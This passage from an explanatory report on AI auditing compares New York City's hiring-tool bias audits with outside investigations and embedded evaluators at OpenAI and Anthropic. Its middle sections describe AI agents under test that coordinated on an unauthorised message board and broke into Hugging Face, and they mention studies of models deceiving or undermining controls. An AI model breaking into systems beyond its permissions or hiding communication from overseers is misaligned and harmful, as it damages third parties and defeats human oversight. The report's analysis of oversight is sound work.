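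Goyal and colleagues' main charts also show only the best of 64 runs at each setting, chosen by its score on the test itself. This makes the charts somewhat optimistic, just as a leaderboard score is when it is picked from many variants. The lie-detection table above uses averages instead. But the results may also understate what this access allows, because a better method than these probes could get more out of it.

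Repeating the lie-detection experiment on other models would take little computing power. Extracting the hidden layers for the main set of transcripts took 2.4 GPU-hours across all four models. But researchers need every level of access to measure how much each one helps, so they could repeat the experiment on a closed frontier model only with the developer's permission.

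## Who audits and on what terms: New York City, OpenAI and Anthropic

Most outside auditors, like researchers who want to study a closed model, depend on the company they examine. Someone has to choose the auditor, set the questions, supply the evidence, pay for the work and decide what the public may read. A New York City law sets the questions and leaves most of the rest to the companies it regulates. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave auditors access, though no law required it, and negotiated the terms themselves.

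### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

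The city's rules define the test. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 136 of 800 women, the rates are 20 and 17 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.85. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, much as Mitchell and colleagues wanted for model cards. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool.

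The employer or the tool's vendor picks the auditor, pays the fee and provides the hiring data. The auditor must have had no part in developing or using the tool and no financial interest in either company, though in practice the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest. Several employers can share one audit of pooled data, which may hide a problem at one of them. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants and the tool advances 30 percent of each. At a second employer, it advances 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The pooled rates are 30 percent for men and 28 percent for women, a ratio of 0.93. The second employer could post that figure, although its own ratio is 0.33.

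For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. An employer whose recruiters also read every application can decide that its tool is exempt, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

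Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them. A low ratio on a public website could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the fines stay low only if the city doesn't check.

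New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

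A complaint system works poorly for this law because a candidate who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. Even with perfect enforcement, readers of a summary would still have to trust the employer's data, because an auditor can calculate a ratio correctly from records that leave out half the applicants.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", but the break-in didn't qualify. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

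OpenAI nevertheless let in three investigators. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third was a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to work on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve" the tests. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. It promises tighter security for its research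 systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a more centralised response to incidents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI had missed chances to notice since late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. OpenAI's own account also covers the agents' communications in May, and this agreement on a fact that embarrasses the company is good reason to believe it.

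Records of this kind, if complete, can establish what the agents wrote and did, but they are much weaker evidence of what the main model would do in other circumstances. An investigator has to run the model to find out whether it would attack again with clearer instructions, or behave once it knew someone was watching. Testing OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards also requires running the model. A tester could run the safeguards over the old messages, but the agents might have acted differently with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI had an understandable reason to restrict a model that had just broken into another company, but the restriction meant the investigators had to infer its tendencies from one episode.

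Time was also short, since three people working ten-hour days for six days would have had about nine seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. They therefore needed AI to do much of the reading. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own models and warned that this could weaken the investigation. It matters somewhat that the credits are a subsidy from the company under investigation, but it would matter more if the model doing the reading missed the same problems as the models it was reading about, or judged them too leniently.

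The report still improved on a company blog post, because it gave the public figures on the scale of the break-in from people who had read the records. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's word. But the investigators had to stay within seven questions, so an important fact outside them could have gone unexamined even if nobody lied. Jackson and Ford call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is a fair judgement of what the public can expect after the next incident, but a bit harsh on the three people who did this much work in six days.

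### Evaluators inside the company

An investigator who arrives after an incident sees only what the company kept. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could notice a problem earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal them.

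Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, says that a team from METR has begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic says it chose this over publication because some safety information could help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should see it and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Other organisations that work with Anthropic get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

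Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. It also had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published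 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A reader therefore learns what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but can't retrace the reasoning. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

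METR used its freedom to disagree, and published a judgment that a company with full control of the wording would probably have left out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

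Anthropic's second large partner is Accenture, the consulting company that built the first version of Rotterdam's fraud model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's incentives differ from METR's. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access and free use of the models. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on a leading model could hurt its other work. But it has far more staff than a small non-profit, and somebody has to pay for large-scale evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

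### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with its own subject. They are METR, Apollo Research, and Transluce and Goodfire, which both study how models behave and work internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

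Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks much like contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that its client might buy has a conflict of interest, though Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of its independence.

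Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review the tests OpenAI runs internally for problems such as deception. They will see selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce writes that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

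Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can also hear disputes about access.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will be able to test at least one. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these internal models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another, it would tell the committee but couldn't tell the public.

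Apollo accepted a different limit, under which it may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo would need the test records or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule helps keep gossip and misunderstandings out of Apollo's reports. But what employees say is often the best evidence for a claim about process, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether some of it reaches the public. Apollo considers its right to describe such limits essential, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

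These terms are still better than OpenAI's old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offered all of them payment that did not depend on the results, and some declined it. Under the newer principles, evaluators should also allow time to fix a problem before they publish it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This is normal practice for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but it can also let a company announce the fix before anyone hears of the problem.

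Critics compared the pilots with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are narrow, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees, she says, "tell you what you’re missing". Apollo's team has a list of approved employees and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

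The pilots give outsiders more access than they had, but fall well short of what Altman promised. Because no law requires the programme, OpenAI alone can decide whether it ever provides the deeper access.

### Three dismissals

There was already a public dispute over who may talk to evaluators. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

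The three researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share information that a policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge what happened, an outsider would need the messages, the policy, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

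Whoever is right, a researcher at OpenAI now has reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator anything unplanned. A list of approved employees may help the people on it, because they know they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has seen something worrying.

### The terms side by side

| | New York bias audits | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
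|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer or vendor | OpenAI, by admitting the team | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who sets the questions | The city | Both sides, in advance | Anthropic in outline | Both sides, in advance |
| What evidence the auditor gets | Hiring data from the employer or vendor | Records, but no queries to the main model | Employee-like access | Selected tests, transcripts and models |
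| Who pays | Employer or vendor | OpenAI gave credits for its models | No fee; Anthropic gives access | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Who publishes | Employer, in summary | The investigators | METR | Transluce, on released models only |
| Who can redact | Employer decides what to add to the required summary | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI can request it |

The company being audited chooses the auditor in all three cases. New York City's is the only audit where an outside authority sets the questions, but also the only one where the auditor doesn't control the published text. A law could require a regulator to set the questions and the auditor to publish the report.

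### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" could describe any of these arrangements, so it is a poor guide for readers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the whole organisation, including its security, computing and decision-making.

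Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is level 2, in which auditors use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. For example, an auditor would have to know that the company had no undeclared servers, a problem that governments have not solved either.

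On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards level 2. The Hugging Face investigation went deeper than an ordinary test in one respect, because the investigators read internal records, but its seven questions covered only a small part of the company. OpenAI's pilots fall somewhere between. These placements are rough, since an arrangement can give auditors excellent access to one training run and none to the decisions about it.

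Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds, for example after a new release. Customers could then see when an audit no longer covers the current model. New York's audits stay valid for a year, however often the vendor updates the tool.

The proposal has many contributors from organisations that conduct such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations would benefit if companies had to buy more auditing, so the proposal's recommendations are worth examining carefully. But the levels could embarrass auditors as easily as help them, because an organisation that had to print "level 1" on its report could not easily present it as a thorough inspection.

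### Trusting the auditor instead

A sceptic can object that none of this lets the public verify anything for itself. Someone who couldn't check Anthropic's claims can't check METR's either, particularly when Anthropic has redacted the evidence, so the public is only taking METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and argues that METR and Anthropic aren't separate enough for the exchange to be worth much. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw.

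How much the public can learn from an auditor's report depends on how likely the auditor is to find and publish bad news. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company has a serious safety problem. One auditor would report 70 percent of real problems and raise a false alarm at 10 percent of sound companies. If this auditor reports nothing wrong, the chance of a problem falls to about 8 percent. A second auditor has the same rate of false alarms but is so restricted, or so friendly to the company, that it would report only 20 percent of real problems. A clean report from this auditor lowers the chance only to about 18 percent. Relying on an auditor's word instead of the company's is therefore an improvement with the first auditor but close to pointless with the second.

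METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which suggests that METR is more like the first auditor. But this is a single case, and METR agreed with Anthropic on the main point, that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR wanted to report that a model was too dangerous to use.

Defenders of auditing reply that investors face the same problem. Investors can't inspect a company's ledgers themselves, but they manage by relying on an accountant who has. Brundage and colleagues make this comparison, which is strongest when it includes the rules that govern the accountant. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting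 Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

Those inspections show why auditors need checking. In 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. Investors would not have known this without the board. The inspectors choose some audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

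An experiment supports this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring factory emissions is much simpler than judging an AI company.

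Amodei draws a comparison with bank supervision, where examiners work inside large banks. A bank can't choose its examiners, send them home or refuse them a document, so they have the authority that Gyges finds METR lacks. However, they mostly keep their findings secret, and their authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions but can't compel Anthropic to do anything.

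The comparisons with accounting and bank examination support auditing in general more than they support the arrangements of 2026. Accountants and bank examiners work under laws that the audited company can't change, and other people check at least some of their work. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and recommend an equivalent of the PCAOB for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving to or from a developer, and work on standard terms, so that companies can't choose the most lenient auditor.
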